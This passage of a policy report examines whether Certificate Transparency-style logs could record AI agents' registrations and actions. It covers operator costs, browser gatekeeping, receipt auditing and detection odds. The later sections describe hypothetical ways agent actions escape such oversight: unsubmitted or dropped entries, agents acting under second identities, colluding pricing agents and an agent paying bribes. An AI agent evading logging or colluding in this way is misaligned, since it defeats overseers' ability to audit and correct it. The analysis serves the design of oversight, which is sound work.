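The reader downloads about 32 kilobytes, whereas the older server would have sent a proof of about one kilobyte. Serving tiles is still cheaper for the operator because a full tile never changes, so caches can serve it to thousands of readers. Only the tree head has to be fresh. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025) describes a set-up in which four front-end servers cache the tiles and pass on requests for the tree head.

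A static log also adds each entry to its tree before sending the receipt, which gives the entry's position. It adds new submissions about once a second. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) describes the effective delay as zero. An honest operator can therefore no longer break its promise by falling behind, but a dishonest one could still sign a receipt for an entry it never adds, because the receipt is the same kind of signature as before.

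The main loss is lookup by hash, which MerkleMap calls the most fundamental operation in the system. A reader now has to get an entry's position from the receipt or from someone else's index. In an agent log, a bank would have to get the receipt from the agent it was dealing with. The change slightly improves the bank's privacy, because a request for a tile shows only that the bank wants one of 256 entries.

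### Running a log with one to three people

Geomys, a small company of open-source maintainers, opened its Tuscolo log in May 2025 on a single server in London. In *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, Valsorda (2025) put the cost at £7,760 ($10,350) a year, which includes £500 a month for hosting and support and the £5,250 price of the server spread over several years. The server's 24 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory were far more than the log needed. Valsorda reported in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (2026) that the log used two cores and 300 megabytes of memory.

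Tuscolo was taking in every certificate that Let's Encrypt issued, so the load was realistic. The comparison with Oak still makes Tuscolo look somewhat cheaper than it is, because the estimate leaves out Geomys's own working time. Valsorda pays for the log himself, partly to prove how cheap one can be.

*You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* argues that one person working business hours can probably keep such a log running, because the target of 99% uptime over three months allows nearly 22 hours of downtime. Certificate authorities can tolerate this because they can switch to another log, but an agent registry with only one log would have no such fallback. Restoring yesterday's backup wouldn't help either, because it would remove entries for which the log had already issued receipts.

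IPng Networks names its three operators, Antonis Chariton, Jeroen Massar and Pim van Pelt. Their two production logs, Gouda and Halloumi, run on separate servers in the same Zurich data centre. Within weeks of Halloumi's launch, a software bug put incorrect data into two entries in its tree. Nobody can correct an append-only log, so IPng Networks retired that shard and started another. A second bug left behind files that made the logs grow, as van Pelt (2025) explained in *Maintenance on IPng's Halloumi and Lipase logs*. Google's engineers wrote the software and fixed the second bug, so this independent operator still depends on a large company for working code.

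Small operators can also end up collecting information about their readers for practical reasons. Tuscolo limits download speed for clients that don't give an email address, because Geomys wants to be able to contact the owner of a faulty program. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, objected that log operators must not impose conditions on reading. Another participant feared that a dishonest operator could use the address to show one monitor a false tree. Ben Cartwright-Cox, who hosts Tuscolo, replied that anyone planning this would use network addresses, which every operator sees anyway. Valsorda dropped a separate limit on unfinished tiles but defended the email rule. Nothing suggests that Geomys has misused the addresses, but for a log of agent activity, a list of its readers could itself be sensitive.

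So far the large certificate authorities have made little use of the small logs. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) counted the receipts in new certificates and found that only Let's Encrypt was spreading its entries evenly over the available logs. Other authorities mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Google's certificate business did so because it was waiting for a software update, and Sectigo because it was working from a list that staff edited by hand. An independent agent log could be run honestly and cheaply and still attract few entries unless relying parties insisted on it.

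### Donors with something to log

Sectigo, a commercial certificate authority, paid a significant part of Oak's costs when the log opened, although the log was meant to expose mistakes by companies like Sectigo. There is an innocent explanation for the gift, which is that Sectigo needed working logs to sell certificates, but an AI developer that paid for an agent log could offer the same explanation.

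ISRG received 40% of its income from sponsorships in the first ten months of 2025, 24% from grants and 23% from other contributions. Its ten-member board includes employees of Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Mozilla and the hosting company OVHcloud, alongside independent members and a representative of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Amazon sells AI models and tools for building agents. If it also sponsored an agent log, it would be funding a log in which its own products appeared.

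Having many donors reduces the danger. A participant in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Can letsencrypt continue to operate without funding from OTF?* cited ISRG's 2024 accounts, in which the top two sponsor tiers supplied 22% of its funding. Losing one of those sponsors would hurt ISRG but probably wouldn't close it.

The Open Technology Fund, a donor to Let's Encrypt, itself depends on the US government. heise online's *After Trump's decree* reports that the fund sued in 2025 after a federal agency withheld its money following a decree by President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026) reports that a judge ruled the agency's action unlawful in March 2026. Let's Encrypt kept operating in the meantime, but a log that relied on one main grant might have closed while its donor waited for the ruling.

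### Closing a log and keeping its history

Operators routinely close a log shard once every certificate in it has expired, because browsers no longer need it. On 19 January 2026 Geomys took an expired Tuscolo shard offline while Chrome still listed it as usable. Ayer warned that this would set off monitors' alarms, which are meant to indicate that a monitor may be missing certificates. Geomys restored read access the same day, and IPng paused its own shutdowns. No live certificate was at risk. In the thread, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), Chrome's Joe DeBlasio said that the shutdown had broken Chrome's policy but apologised for not having explained what Chrome expected.

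Larger companies can be just as abrupt. In May 2026 DigiCert, a major certificate authority, gave nine days' notice that it would turn off several old logs. Let's Encrypt had given at least six months' notice for Oak. Valsorda asked DigiCert to archive the two newest logs before shutting them down. The day before the deadline, he pointed out that DigiCert's download limits meant an outsider would need about a month and a half to copy each one. DigiCert then postponed the shutdown of those two logs and raised the limit (thread begun by Roos, 2026, in *DigiCert*). Valsorda had both copies by 8 June.

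The copies were for an archive that Valsorda had begun the previous September. His *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) describes one tool that downloads an old log, rebuilds its tree and checks the result against the operator's last tree head. A second tool packs the log into zip files of about 16.8 million entries each, with enough hashes to verify each file separately. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, hosts the zip files. His first sample held 91 million entries in 61 gibibytes.

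Google had kept mirrors of many old logs, but it began turning them off in January 2026 and will create no new ones. *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) directed readers to the Internet Archive and invited log operators to archive their own logs. The expired Tuscolo shard was too big for the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item, so Geomys shares it by torrent, which lets users download pieces from one another. The history of the web's certificates now depends partly on this small company continuing to share the file. Ayer doubted that new monitors could reasonably be expected to use the torrent.

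### Whether agents would cost more

IPng Networks estimates that about 17 million certificates are issued worldwide each day. Its load tests reached about 5,000 entries a second with one program and 12,000 with another. The higher rate is roughly a billion entries a day, enough to record a thousand daily actions by each of a million agents. If agents ever generated as many records as the US stock market's audit trail did in 2024, the log would have to take in entries at about 400 times that rate.

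The storage and bandwidth a log needs depend heavily on what each entry contains. With one 32-byte hash per action and another for its place in the tree, a billion actions a day would fill about 23 terabytes a year. That is more than Tuscolo needs, but a small organisation could probably run the log for tens of thousands of dollars a year, and submitters could reduce the volume by batching. If each entry instead held a two-kilobyte description of the action, the log would grow by about 730 terabytes a year. Each monitor would need about 185 megabits per second to keep up with the log, compared with the roughly 250 that all of Tuscolo's readers together were using in April 2026.

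Certificate logs save money in two other ways that an agent log might not. They can discard old shards because certificates expire, whereas an agent log may have to keep records for years in case a dispute over what an agent bought reaches court. They also accept any certificate issued by an authority on an approved list, so the operator rarely has to judge an entry. An agent registry's operator would have to deal with refused applicants and contested suspensions. ISRG lists 25 staff for all its projects, including one general counsel, and IPng's three operators describe their witness service as "best-effort".

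Certificates are public documents, so a thief or an official gains little by getting into a certificate log. A log of readable actions would attract both. Nonprofits already receive legal demands. ISRG's *Legal Transparency Report* (2026) counts 16 criminal subpoenas and two court orders that ISRG complied with in the second half of 2025, all concerning Let's Encrypt. ISRG promises to fight any request for a back door and says it has never received one, but a group of three volunteers might not be able to afford the lawyers to do so. A small operator would therefore be much safer holding only hashes.

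## Many operators approved by the software that relies on them: Certificate Transparency

Several organisations, some of them rivals, run the web's certificate logs, and browser makers decide whose receipts to accept. People who favour this arrangement think that agent logs should not depend on choosing one operator either. If every entry needs receipts from two operators, neither can hide it alone. A firm that one operator refuses can go to another, and if an operator closes, the others keep running.

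Someone still has to choose the operators, because a cheat can choose among them too. To hide a certificate, a dishonest authority needs two operators that will issue receipts and never publish the entry. Suppose that each operator has an independent 5% chance of being willing to do this. With *n* operators to choose from, the authority's chance of finding two is:

```
P = 1 − 0.95^n − n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1)

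n = 2:     0.25%
n = 8:     about 6%
n = 100:   about 96%
```

The 5% is invented, but the pattern holds for any such figure. Each extra operator makes it harder to shut out an honest submitter, but also makes it easier for a dishonest one to hide something. Whoever approves the operators therefore has to keep the list fairly short or vet the operators well.

### Getting a log into Chrome

A new operator starts by opening a report on the public issue tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, opening the report counts as a declaration that the applicant is organisationally independent of every operator already on Chrome's list. The applicant must tell Google if that changes, for instance if another operator buys it. The policy doesn't describe any check on the declaration, such as a review of the company's ownership.

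Chrome's *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update* (Sleevi, 2015) defined an independent log as one that "does not share infrastructure or administrative access" with another. Today's declaration covers organisations but not their machines or software. While testing a monitor, Suvorov (2026), in *Static CT Logs*, found that most logs of the newer static design run one of two programs, Sunlight or TesseraCT. One bug could therefore affect several operators that Chrome counts as independent.

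Google then tests the log, normally for 30 days (Ayer, 2025, *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*). It submits its own certificates to see whether they appear on time, and checks that the log only grows and looks the same from every point of view. The log has to keep accepting these test certificates as long as it stays on the list.

After a log passes, up-to-date copies of Chrome accept its receipts, but older copies have lists that don't include it yet. Google publishes a new list every day, and under its *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without an update stops checking receipts. After 70 days, every copy that still checks receipts will therefore have the new log on its list, and Google marks the log as usable. People with very old copies lose the protection of those checks. A new operator can expect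 to wait about 100 days in all.

Once listed, a log must be available at least 99% of the time by Google's measurements. It must add each promised entry within 24 hours, or one minute if it uses the static design, and it must never show conflicting versions of itself. Google also forbids conditions on reading the log, and Ayer objected on those grounds when Geomys asked for email addresses.

The rules on when a log may refuse a certificate do the most to prevent capture. Google expects a log to accept certificates from every authority that Chrome trusts. The log can refuse a certificate that falls outside the log's range of expiry dates, and the operator's application may add up to three other grounds: the certificate has expired, its issuer has revoked it, or it isn't meant for a web server. If the log can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked, it has to accept it. An operator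 therefore has almost no permitted way to exclude an authority it dislikes. Agent registries have no comparable rule, and one would be harder to write, because checking who is behind an agent takes more judgement than reading an expiry date.

Google expects operators to report any breach on a public mailing list. According to slides hosted by Transparency.dev, Chrome's security engineers take turns handling these incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. Google accepts that it can't tell a deliberate breach from an accident, so its guide to log states gives any serious or sustained breach the highest severity, and Chrome retires the log. This policy is sensible because capture is hard to prove, and nobody has to establish why an entry is missing. Past removals include logs run by Izenpe and the security company Venafi.

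However, Google may remove a log "at any time, and for any reason", even without a breach. It also includes logs at its "sole discretion", and its policy describes no way to appeal.

Removing a log could break every website whose certificate depends on it. To limit the damage, Chrome still counts receipts that a log issued before its retirement, as long as the certificate also has a receipt from a log in good standing. But in May 2022 a website's two-year-old certificate began to fail Chrome's check because Chrome had by then retired all four of the logs that issued its receipts, as Ayer explained in the thread *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022*.

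### Three browsers and two lists

Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three logs for a longer one. At least two of the receipts must come from different operators. Chrome treats operators as different if they have separate entries in Google's list, so the protection against collusion depends on Google correctly judging which operators are separate.

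Apple asks for the same number of receipts but keeps its own list of logs. It also requires 99% uptime and can reject or retire any log at its discretion. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, recognises the logs on Chrome's list and tells operators to apply through Google, as Ben Wilson (2025) announced in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*.

| | Chrome | Apple | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an operator applies | Public issue tracker | Email | Through Google |
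| Which logs count | Those on Google's list | Those on Apple's list | Those on Google's list, except any that Mozilla disqualifies |
| Receipts needed | 2, or 3 for certificates valid over 180 days | The same | The same |

Microsoft's browser, Edge, also uses Chrome's list. Yandex, a Russian internet company, maintains a separate list for its own browser, according to its *Certificate Transparency policy*. But most web users depend on a list made by Google or Apple, and certificate authorities want their certificates to work with both.

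In December 2025 many certificate authorities got this wrong. Barks (2025) asked on a Mozilla mailing list, in *Why didn’t apple trust Wyvern2027h1 and sphinx2027h1 ctlog?*, about two DigiCert logs for certificates expiring in early 2027. Chrome had accepted both, but neither was on Apple's list. Ayer searched his company's database of log entries and published a warning, *Attention CAs* (2025), that named ten authorities. He withdrew one name the next day after finding a bug in his search. By the following week he had found 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected, and only five of them had fixed their systems. Two of the 16 had also damaged some of their receipts when copying them into certificates.

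Two of Google's own logs had also reached Chrome's list 40 days late, which Ayer could trace to someone setting a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. He couldn't explain what had happened at Apple, which has no public tracker. DigiCert might have forgotten to apply, or Apple might have been slow. If Apple ever kept a log off its list for selfish reasons, outsiders would see much the same thing.

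Website owners suffered the consequences. The authorities hadn't broken any rule that could lose them their own approval, but people with iPhones couldn't open some of their customers' sites. A reader told Ayer that a relative's business site, hosted by GoDaddy, was showing warnings in Apple's browser for this reason.

The episode exposes a weakness in having several gatekeepers. A log is safe for an authority to use only if every important list includes it, so extra gatekeepers reduce the choice of logs that extra operators provide. A month before the failures, Rob Stradling of Sectigo publicly asked Apple in the thread *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025) whether it would approve more 2027 logs in time. Apple then listed only Sectigo's as usable, and no certificate could have met the two-operator rule with those alone, so he was in effect asking Apple to approve his competitors' logs.

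### The receipt that had to come from Google

Until April 2022, Chrome also required one receipt from a log that Google ran. O'Brien (2022) wrote in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that Google made the rule when few people had experience running logs for the whole web, and that it wanted to be sure at least one log would be reliable.

Apple was the first to move away from depending on one operator. From April 2021 its policy called for receipts from different operators because of the "inherent risk" of getting them all from one, although Apple did not at first enforce this in its software, according to Clint Wilson (2021) in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*. Chrome followed a year later. O'Brien explained that logs had become more reliable and that Chrome could now react quickly when one failed. Chrome had also begun auditing a small share of receipts.

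In *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*, Ristić (2022) welcomed the change because Google's logs would no longer be a single point of failure, "at least in theory". Educated Guesswork is more sceptical, arguing that the audit makes Google the guarantor that a certificate has been published, since the check runs against Google's records. Authorities no longer have to use Google's log, but Chrome still depends on Google to discover that another operator has broken a promise.

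### Who the operators are

Chrome's list had six operators in 2023. In 2026 there are at least eight. Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt are based in the United States. TrustAsia is Chinese, IPng Networks is Swiss, and Geomys runs its log in London.

The requirement for two operators does little to protect against the American government, because an American court order could reach five of the eight operators. It protects better against a government that can reach only one.

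Google, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia also issue certificates, so most log operators are among the organisations the logs are meant to monitor. An authority with its own log needs only one other operator's help to hide a certificate. If each of the other seven operators had the same invented 5% chance of cheating, the authority would have about a 30% chance of finding a willing one, compared with 6% for an authority without a log, which would need two.

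The large authorities already use their own logs for a good share of their receipts. In April 2026 Valsorda found that DigiCert used its own logs and Google's, while Sectigo used one of its own and one of Google's. So for most certificates from either company, Google was the only outside operator that had promised to publish them. GoDaddy got its receipts from Google, DigiCert and Cloudflare.

A participant in the same discussion thought that most authorities still used a Google log because of the old rule. An engineer at Google's own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, partly confirmed this. Four years after Chrome stopped requiring a Google receipt, the authority was still waiting for a software update meant in part to reflect the change. An operator may therefore keep most of the business even after a gatekeeper drops a rule that favours it.

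Apple's current rules also help the established operators. Stradling pointed out in that discussion that Apple still requires at least one receipt from a log that uses the older design. Geomys and IPng Networks run only static logs, so they can supplement the larger operators but can't yet replace them.

### A gatekeeper with several jobs

Google makes Chrome, the most popular browser. It writes Chrome's log policy, tests the logs, decides which ones Chrome accepts and audits them afterwards. It also runs logs and issues certificates. If it wanted to favour its own logs, it could approve rivals slowly or write technical rules that suited its systems.

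There is little sign that it has done so. In a post on Chromium's issue tracker, Google's log team proposed closing some of its older logs to new entries in 2019, partly to answer concerns that it ran too many. Chrome retired several Google logs in 2022, and the timer mistake in 2025 held back Google's own logs. Google Trust Services describes itself and the Chrome team as independent and "organizationally far apart". Outsiders can't check that, but it would help explain why the authority took so long to catch up with Chrome's rules.

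Google has used its power more forcefully against other software that relied on its list. A small open-source library, maintained by one person in his spare time, let Android apps check receipts. It downloaded Chrome's list every time an app started. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes how apps from McDonald's, UPS and several banks began to crash on opening, affecting tens of millions of users. The library expected the list in an exact format and failed when it received a different one. The same thing had happened in 2022.

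Google's terms prohibit other software from using the list to enforce logging without written permission, which Mozilla asked for and received. In January 2026 Google stopped adding logs to the version it sends to unauthorised apps, as DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*. It also planned to add two fake logs, called "mimics", to that version and publish their private keys. Anyone could then create receipts from the mimics, so app makers could keep their apps working, but an app that accepted those receipts would no longer get any real protection from checking them. Google also planned short, deliberate outages from July to push developers off the list. A developer who was still replacing the old checks warned in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* that an outage would cut off millions of users.

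Google had a good reason for this, because it couldn't respond freely to a bad log if every change to the list might crash a bank's app. But Google identifies who is requesting the list and sends different versions to different parties. It did this openly, and anyone can request the frozen version for testing. A gatekeeper acting in secret could use the same technique to make one group of users accept a log that everyone else rejects.

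Google has also extended its control over certificate issuers. Until recently, an issuer could leave a certificate unlogged for a customer who wanted to keep a site private, and the only penalty was that browsers would reject the certificate. DigiCert says Google's rules for approving issuers now require logging, and it announced that from June 2026 it would log every public certificate, including those it issues for testing.

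The main defence of this system is that people argue about most of these decisions in public. Applications and incidents at Chrome have public threads, and Google publishes the uptime figures it uses to judge logs, as DeBlasio (2026) described in *Additional log compliance monitoring data available*. Outsiders also influence the results, as when Stradling, who works for a competing operator, suggested the mimic logs and Google adopted the idea. Ayer could trace the error at Chrome but not the one at Apple, which supports this defence. Still, outsiders can only persuade Google, because no outside body has the power to overrule it.

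Defenders also point out that a browser maker suffers from its own bad decisions. If Chrome trusts a dishonest log, criminals can impersonate websites to Chrome's users. If it removes logs carelessly, websites stop working and people may switch browsers. Google therefore has a strong reason to keep dishonest logs out. But it has much less reason to care whether a small operator gets any business, or whether five of the eight operators answer to the same government, because users are unlikely to notice either problem.

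### Whether agents have anything like a browser

Chrome has power over logs because it can reject certificates. Educated Guesswork describes the early years as a game of chicken between Google and the certificate authorities. If Chrome had rejected unlogged certificates while many sites still used them, its users would have switched to a browser that worked. Google first had to persuade enough authorities to join, partly by making technical compromises, before Chrome could break the few remaining sites without losing many users. The threat was credible because nearly all users reach nearly all websites through a handful of browsers, and few sites would buy certificates that fail in Chrome.

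Nothing yet holds that position for agents. The travel firm's agent might buy its seat to Lisbon through the airline's booking interface, through another company's agent, or by using the airline's website as a person would. Each airline, bank and shop runs its own software and would have to choose its own list of logs. An airline that turned away agents that didn't use the logs on its list would lose sales to its competitors, and few airlines are large enough to make the agents' owners comply. If many businesses did keep lists, agents' owners would face the same problem as the certificate authorities in 2025, but with dozens of lists to satisfy instead of two.

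Logging is also easier for a browser to check. A secure connection can't begin without a certificate, so Chrome can detect missing receipts immediately. A shop, however, may not be able to tell an unlogged agent from a human customer. It would have to recognise these agents before it could refuse them, and a strict test would probably turn away people as well.

Even a gatekeeper that could recognise every agent could enforce a log of identities more easily than a log of actions. An airline could refuse any agent that had no receipt for its registration, much as Chrome refuses a certificate without one. It could also demand a receipt for the booking. But it can't demand receipts for things the agent did elsewhere, because it doesn't know about them.

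The closest equivalents to browsers are probably companies that handle payments or web traffic for many shops. If one of them gained the power to decide which agent logs are trusted, it might not face the same pressure to choose carefully as a browser maker does. Chrome can lose users when it trusts a bad log, but a payment network could write its contracts so that the shop bears the loss.

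## Can anyone tell when an entry has been left out?

A browser maker or payment network can punish an operator only for omissions that someone discovers. Whether anyone discovers an omission depends on how the entry went missing, but people who would let a developer or platform run its own log assume that someone will.

Suppose the travel firm's agent buys the seat to Lisbon, and the log should hold a hash of the purchase. The company hosting the agent might never submit the hash, or the log's operator might refuse it. The operator might also accept the hash and return a receipt but never add it to the tree, or add it three weeks late, after the customer has given up on a refund.

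| What happened | Evidence left behind | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Never submitted | Nothing in the log | Someone with another record of the purchase |
| Refused | At most an error message, usually unsigned | The submitter, or a tester who submits similar entries |
| Accepted, then dropped | A signed receipt with no matching entry | Anyone who has the receipt |
| Delayed | A timestamp much earlier than the first tree head that covers the entry | Anyone who has kept the tree heads |

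A dropped entry leaves the strongest evidence, the signed receipt. A refusal is much harder to prove, because the operator can answer a complaint by saying the request never arrived. A gatekeeper could require operators to sign their refusals, but a dishonest operator would just not answer.

A company that runs both the agent and the log can leave out an entry by never submitting it, so it has no need to refuse or drop one. The log's receipts are useful as evidence only if the company must give them to outsiders, such as an airline that sold the agent a seat.

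### How Chrome checks receipts

In Certificate Transparency, the merge delay is the time between an operator signing a receipt and adding the entry to its tree. Until the maximum delay has passed, a missing entry does not show that the operator left it out. Educated Guesswork points out that a dishonest certificate authority working with two dishonest logs can always make a false certificate look recent. The browser then has no grounds to reject it, and at best someone discovers the deception later.

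After the deadline, someone with the receipt needs to check that the entry is in the log. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to do this, Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) explain that only browsers reliably see receipts in use. But a browser that asked the log for proof would expose the user's browsing. A browser can check Google's list of dangerous sites on the user's own computer because the list is fairly short, but it can't easily do the same with logs that hold billions of entries. A browser that finds an omission also has to tell someone with the power to act on it.

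Chrome sends its checks to Google. Users who choose Enhanced Safe Browsing, a setting that shares extra data with Google, upload a random sample of the certificates and receipts they encounter. DeBlasio (2021) proposed a more private check for people on the default setting in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*. DeBlasio (2023) confirmed in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* that people who turn Safe Browsing off take no part.

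Under the default setting, Chrome selects about one connection in 10,000 and picks one receipt from the certificate. It ignores the receipt if it is among 1,024 common ones that Google has already sent to every copy of Chrome. Otherwise, it hashes the log entry that the receipt promises and sends Google the first 20 bits of the hash, a length set in *sct auditing reporter*, a file in Chromium's source code. Google replies with the endings of all the hashes it has that start with those bits, and Chrome looks for its own among them. If the hash is missing when Google should have it, Chrome uploads the certificate, the receipt and the site's name. Each copy of Chrome can make at most three of these uploads in total.

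Twenty bits allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different beginnings. If the logs hold a billion current certificates, about 1,000 of them share each beginning. But Google could usually narrow these candidates to about two, according to *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), because more than 95% of page loads go to the million most popular domains. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team agreed that the team had overlooked this, but he considered the loss of privacy small because Chrome checks so few connections.

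The checks do find mistakes. Chris Thompson, another Chrome engineer, told Lehmkuhl that they had detected receipts for unlogged certificates, most recently from Sectigo's Sabre2025h1 log. DeBlasio wrote that the system "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for unintended failures.

*Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) had already listed ways to evade the original version. An attacker could use a false certificate against only a few people. The attacker could also watch a victim's traffic to learn whether the browser sends reports, or block the reports for as long as the victim stays on a network the attacker controls.

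In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) used software to search a model of the protocol for attacks. If the logs and the monitor are honest, the evidence always identifies the authority responsible for a false certificate. If a log is dishonest, an honest monitor can download the whole log, find nothing and blame nobody. Checking receipts removes the need to trust the log, but only if the auditor is honest. An auditor could receive proof of an omission and ignore it, and nobody else could tell whether the proof had ever arrived. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the auditor also signs a receipt for the browser. This is a good reason to have an agent log audited by someone who doesn't depend on the operator for business.

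More private lookups could let Chrome check more receipts. Private information retrieval lets someone look up a database entry without the database's owner learning which one. *ZipPIR* (2026) proposes having each browser save up receipts and check a fixed number at regular intervals, so that the server can do much of the work in advance. But Meiklejohn and colleagues caution that many such proposals leave open how the browser can privately report a missing certificate.

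### Aviator's missed deadline

In October 2016 a Google log called Aviator missed its 24-hour deadline for adding certificates, a task that normally took it about an hour and a half. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) gives the company's account. On 16 October a few clients with no ill intent submitted far more certificates than Aviator could process, and its protection against flooding did not start when expected. The delay reached 26.2 hours. The ranges in Google's report add up to about 182,500 late entries.

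Google tried to reduce the backlog by blocking new submissions without notice, one kind for an hour and another for nearly five. Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued that the rules were impossible to follow, because an operator receiving valid certificates faster than it can process them must either fall behind or turn some away, and he considered both violations. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team disagreed, because Chrome would count blocked submissions as downtime and the rules allow some downtime.

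Chrome did not disqualify Aviator. Sleevi (2016), in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, explained that one missed deadline was not an immediate security concern, and that zero tolerance would make running a log too risky. He also expected some people to suspect favouritism towards a Google log, so the team running Aviator agreed to close it to new certificates. The log closed to them on 1 December, and Chrome continued to count its existing receipts (Sleevi, 2016, *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown*).

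The delay was easy to prove and probably did little harm, because every late certificate eventually appeared. Sleevi calculated that the failure could have hidden a false certificate for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed. The blocked submissions left less evidence, and Google's own report is the main source for how long the blocking lasted.

Other operators have made the same choice. In February 2025, Chrome found several hundred certificates that the Sabre2025h1 log had failed to add on time (DeBlasio, 2025, *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations*). Sectigo, the log's operator, blocked submissions for about two days while it caught up. The log missed its deadline again in March, and Sectigo's Martijn Katerbarg called stricter limits on submissions "the lesser of two evils". He was probably right about certificates, but a strict deadline gives an operator a reason to refuse entries, and that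 would matter more in an agent registry with only one log.

An operator can also cause harm without breaking its deadline. Suppose the travel firm revokes a stolen agent key at 9 a.m., and the operator publishes the revocation at 8 a.m. the next day. That would meet a 24-hour deadline, but the thief could buy tickets for 23 hours. An agent log would need to publish revocations within seconds or minutes.

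A delay can be hard to prove if nobody has the receipt. In May 2026, Ayer found entries whose timestamps implied a missed deadline in a log awaiting Chrome's approval. The operator said it had never returned receipts for them. Ayer argued in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (2026) that the signed tree head should be enough proof, because an operator colluding with an authority would never give the receipt to an outsider. Philippe Boneff replied that a deadline means something different for newer logs, which add an entry before issuing its receipt. If an agent log's rules established in advance that a signed tree head is enough to prove a delay, outsiders could check for delays without collecting receipts.

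### What a random check catches

Auditors have to sample receipts, because an auditor who picks entries out of the log will never pick a missing one. Suppose they check each receipt with probability *p*, and the operator has dropped *n* entries. The chance of catching at least one omission is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 1%,     n = 100:      1 − 0.99^100 = about 63%
p = 1%,     n = 1:        1%
p = 0.01%,  n = 100:      about 1%
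p = 0.01%,  n = 30,000:   about 95%
```

An operator that drops 100 entries is more likely than not to be caught, but one that drops a single chosen entry has a 99% chance of going undetected. The last two lines use Chrome's rate of one in 10,000.

Treitz uses the same formula for certificates, but there *n* is the number of times a false certificate reaches a browser taking part in the checks. One certificate may reach thousands of browsers, so hiding even one entry can carry a real risk of detection. An agent's registration is similar, because every shop the agent visits could check the registration's receipt. A receipt for one purchase may reach only the airline and the customer, so auditors would have only one or two chances to notice the missing entry. Random checks therefore protect a log of identities much better than a log of actions.

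The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which receipts auditors will check. An operator that knows which customers never check their receipts can drop those customers' entries without being caught.

A simple condition shows how large a penalty would have to be to deter an operator that cares only about money:

```
chance of detection × penalty > gain from the omission
```

Suppose hiding an incident is worth $1 million to a company, and each entry it drops has an independent 1% chance of being detected. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company if it needed to drop only one entry, but about $1.6 million would be enough if it needed to drop 100. These figures are only illustrative, because real companies also worry about their reputation and about employees who might talk, and a manager may not weigh the odds this carefully.

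Very large penalties would also punish honest operators that lose entries by accident. In the Aviator discussion, Sleevi wrote that removing a log shouldn't seriously damage its operator's reputation, and others feared that harsh treatment would discourage anyone from running one. That leniency makes sense for certificates, but it would do little to deter a developer from hiding a serious incident. Checking more receipts would be better than raising the penalty, because it poses less risk to honest operators.

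### Entries that nobody submitted

None of these checks can find an entry that nobody submitted, because no receipt exists for it. The remedies all depend on someone outside the company knowing that the action happened.

The simplest safeguard is to refuse to deal with an agent that can't show a receipt. An airline, for example, would demand a receipt for the booking before issuing the ticket. It would also have to see the record behind the hash and confirm that it describes this booking, since an agent could otherwise present a receipt for something harmless. This fails if the airline is willing to make the sale without a receipt. It also doesn't stop an agent that breaks into a system, because that agent doesn't need its victim's consent.

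Numbering each agent's actions would reveal some missing entries. Suppose the travel firm's agent has to include a sequential number in every request, and it books a hotel as 58, something its owner wants to hide as 59 and a car as 60. If the log skips from 58 to 60, anyone can see that an entry is missing. The agent could avoid the gap by numbering the car request 59 as well, but then two suppliers would have requests with the same number and could discover this by comparing them.

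Chaining the entries, as *The Agent Record* does, has a similar effect, because removing an event from the middle breaks the chain. But neither method exposes an action that the agent never numbered or chained, or one that it took under a second identity. If the record ends at entry 58, neither method shows whether the agent stopped acting or only stopped logging. A rule requiring an entry every ten minutes, even when nothing has happened, would reveal the gap, but not what the agent did during it.

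Sending each entry to several logs guards against a dishonest operator. If the rules specified which logs each entry must go to, monitors could find omissions by comparing them. A submitter could also include the first log's receipt in the entry it sends to the second, so that any reader of the second log could check that the first contains the entry. But neither method can detect an action that a company hides by not submitting it to any log.

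The most promising remedy is to check the log against the other side's records, such as the airline's record of the sale. The shared tracking number in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design would make the two sides' records easier to match. Their September draft adds an option for agents to send records directly to each other as they work, so that each side has a copy of the other's records. It warns that this requires more trust in the companies running the agents than an independent store would.

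Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack without a log from the agent's developer, which shows how valuable the other side's records can be. But as the victim, the company had a strong reason to investigate, and it had the staff to do so. A small shop might not keep its records or have time to compare them with a log.

These records don't help when both sides want to hide what they did. Two sellers' pricing agents might agree to raise their prices, or an agent might pay a bribe to an official's agent. Neither side would submit an entry, demand a receipt or report a missing number. A bank might still have a record of the bribe, but an agreement on prices may involve no payment. Finding it would probably take an informant, or an investigator with the power to search both companies' systems. The records also don't help with actions inside a developer's own systems, which involve no second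 party.

### Known failures

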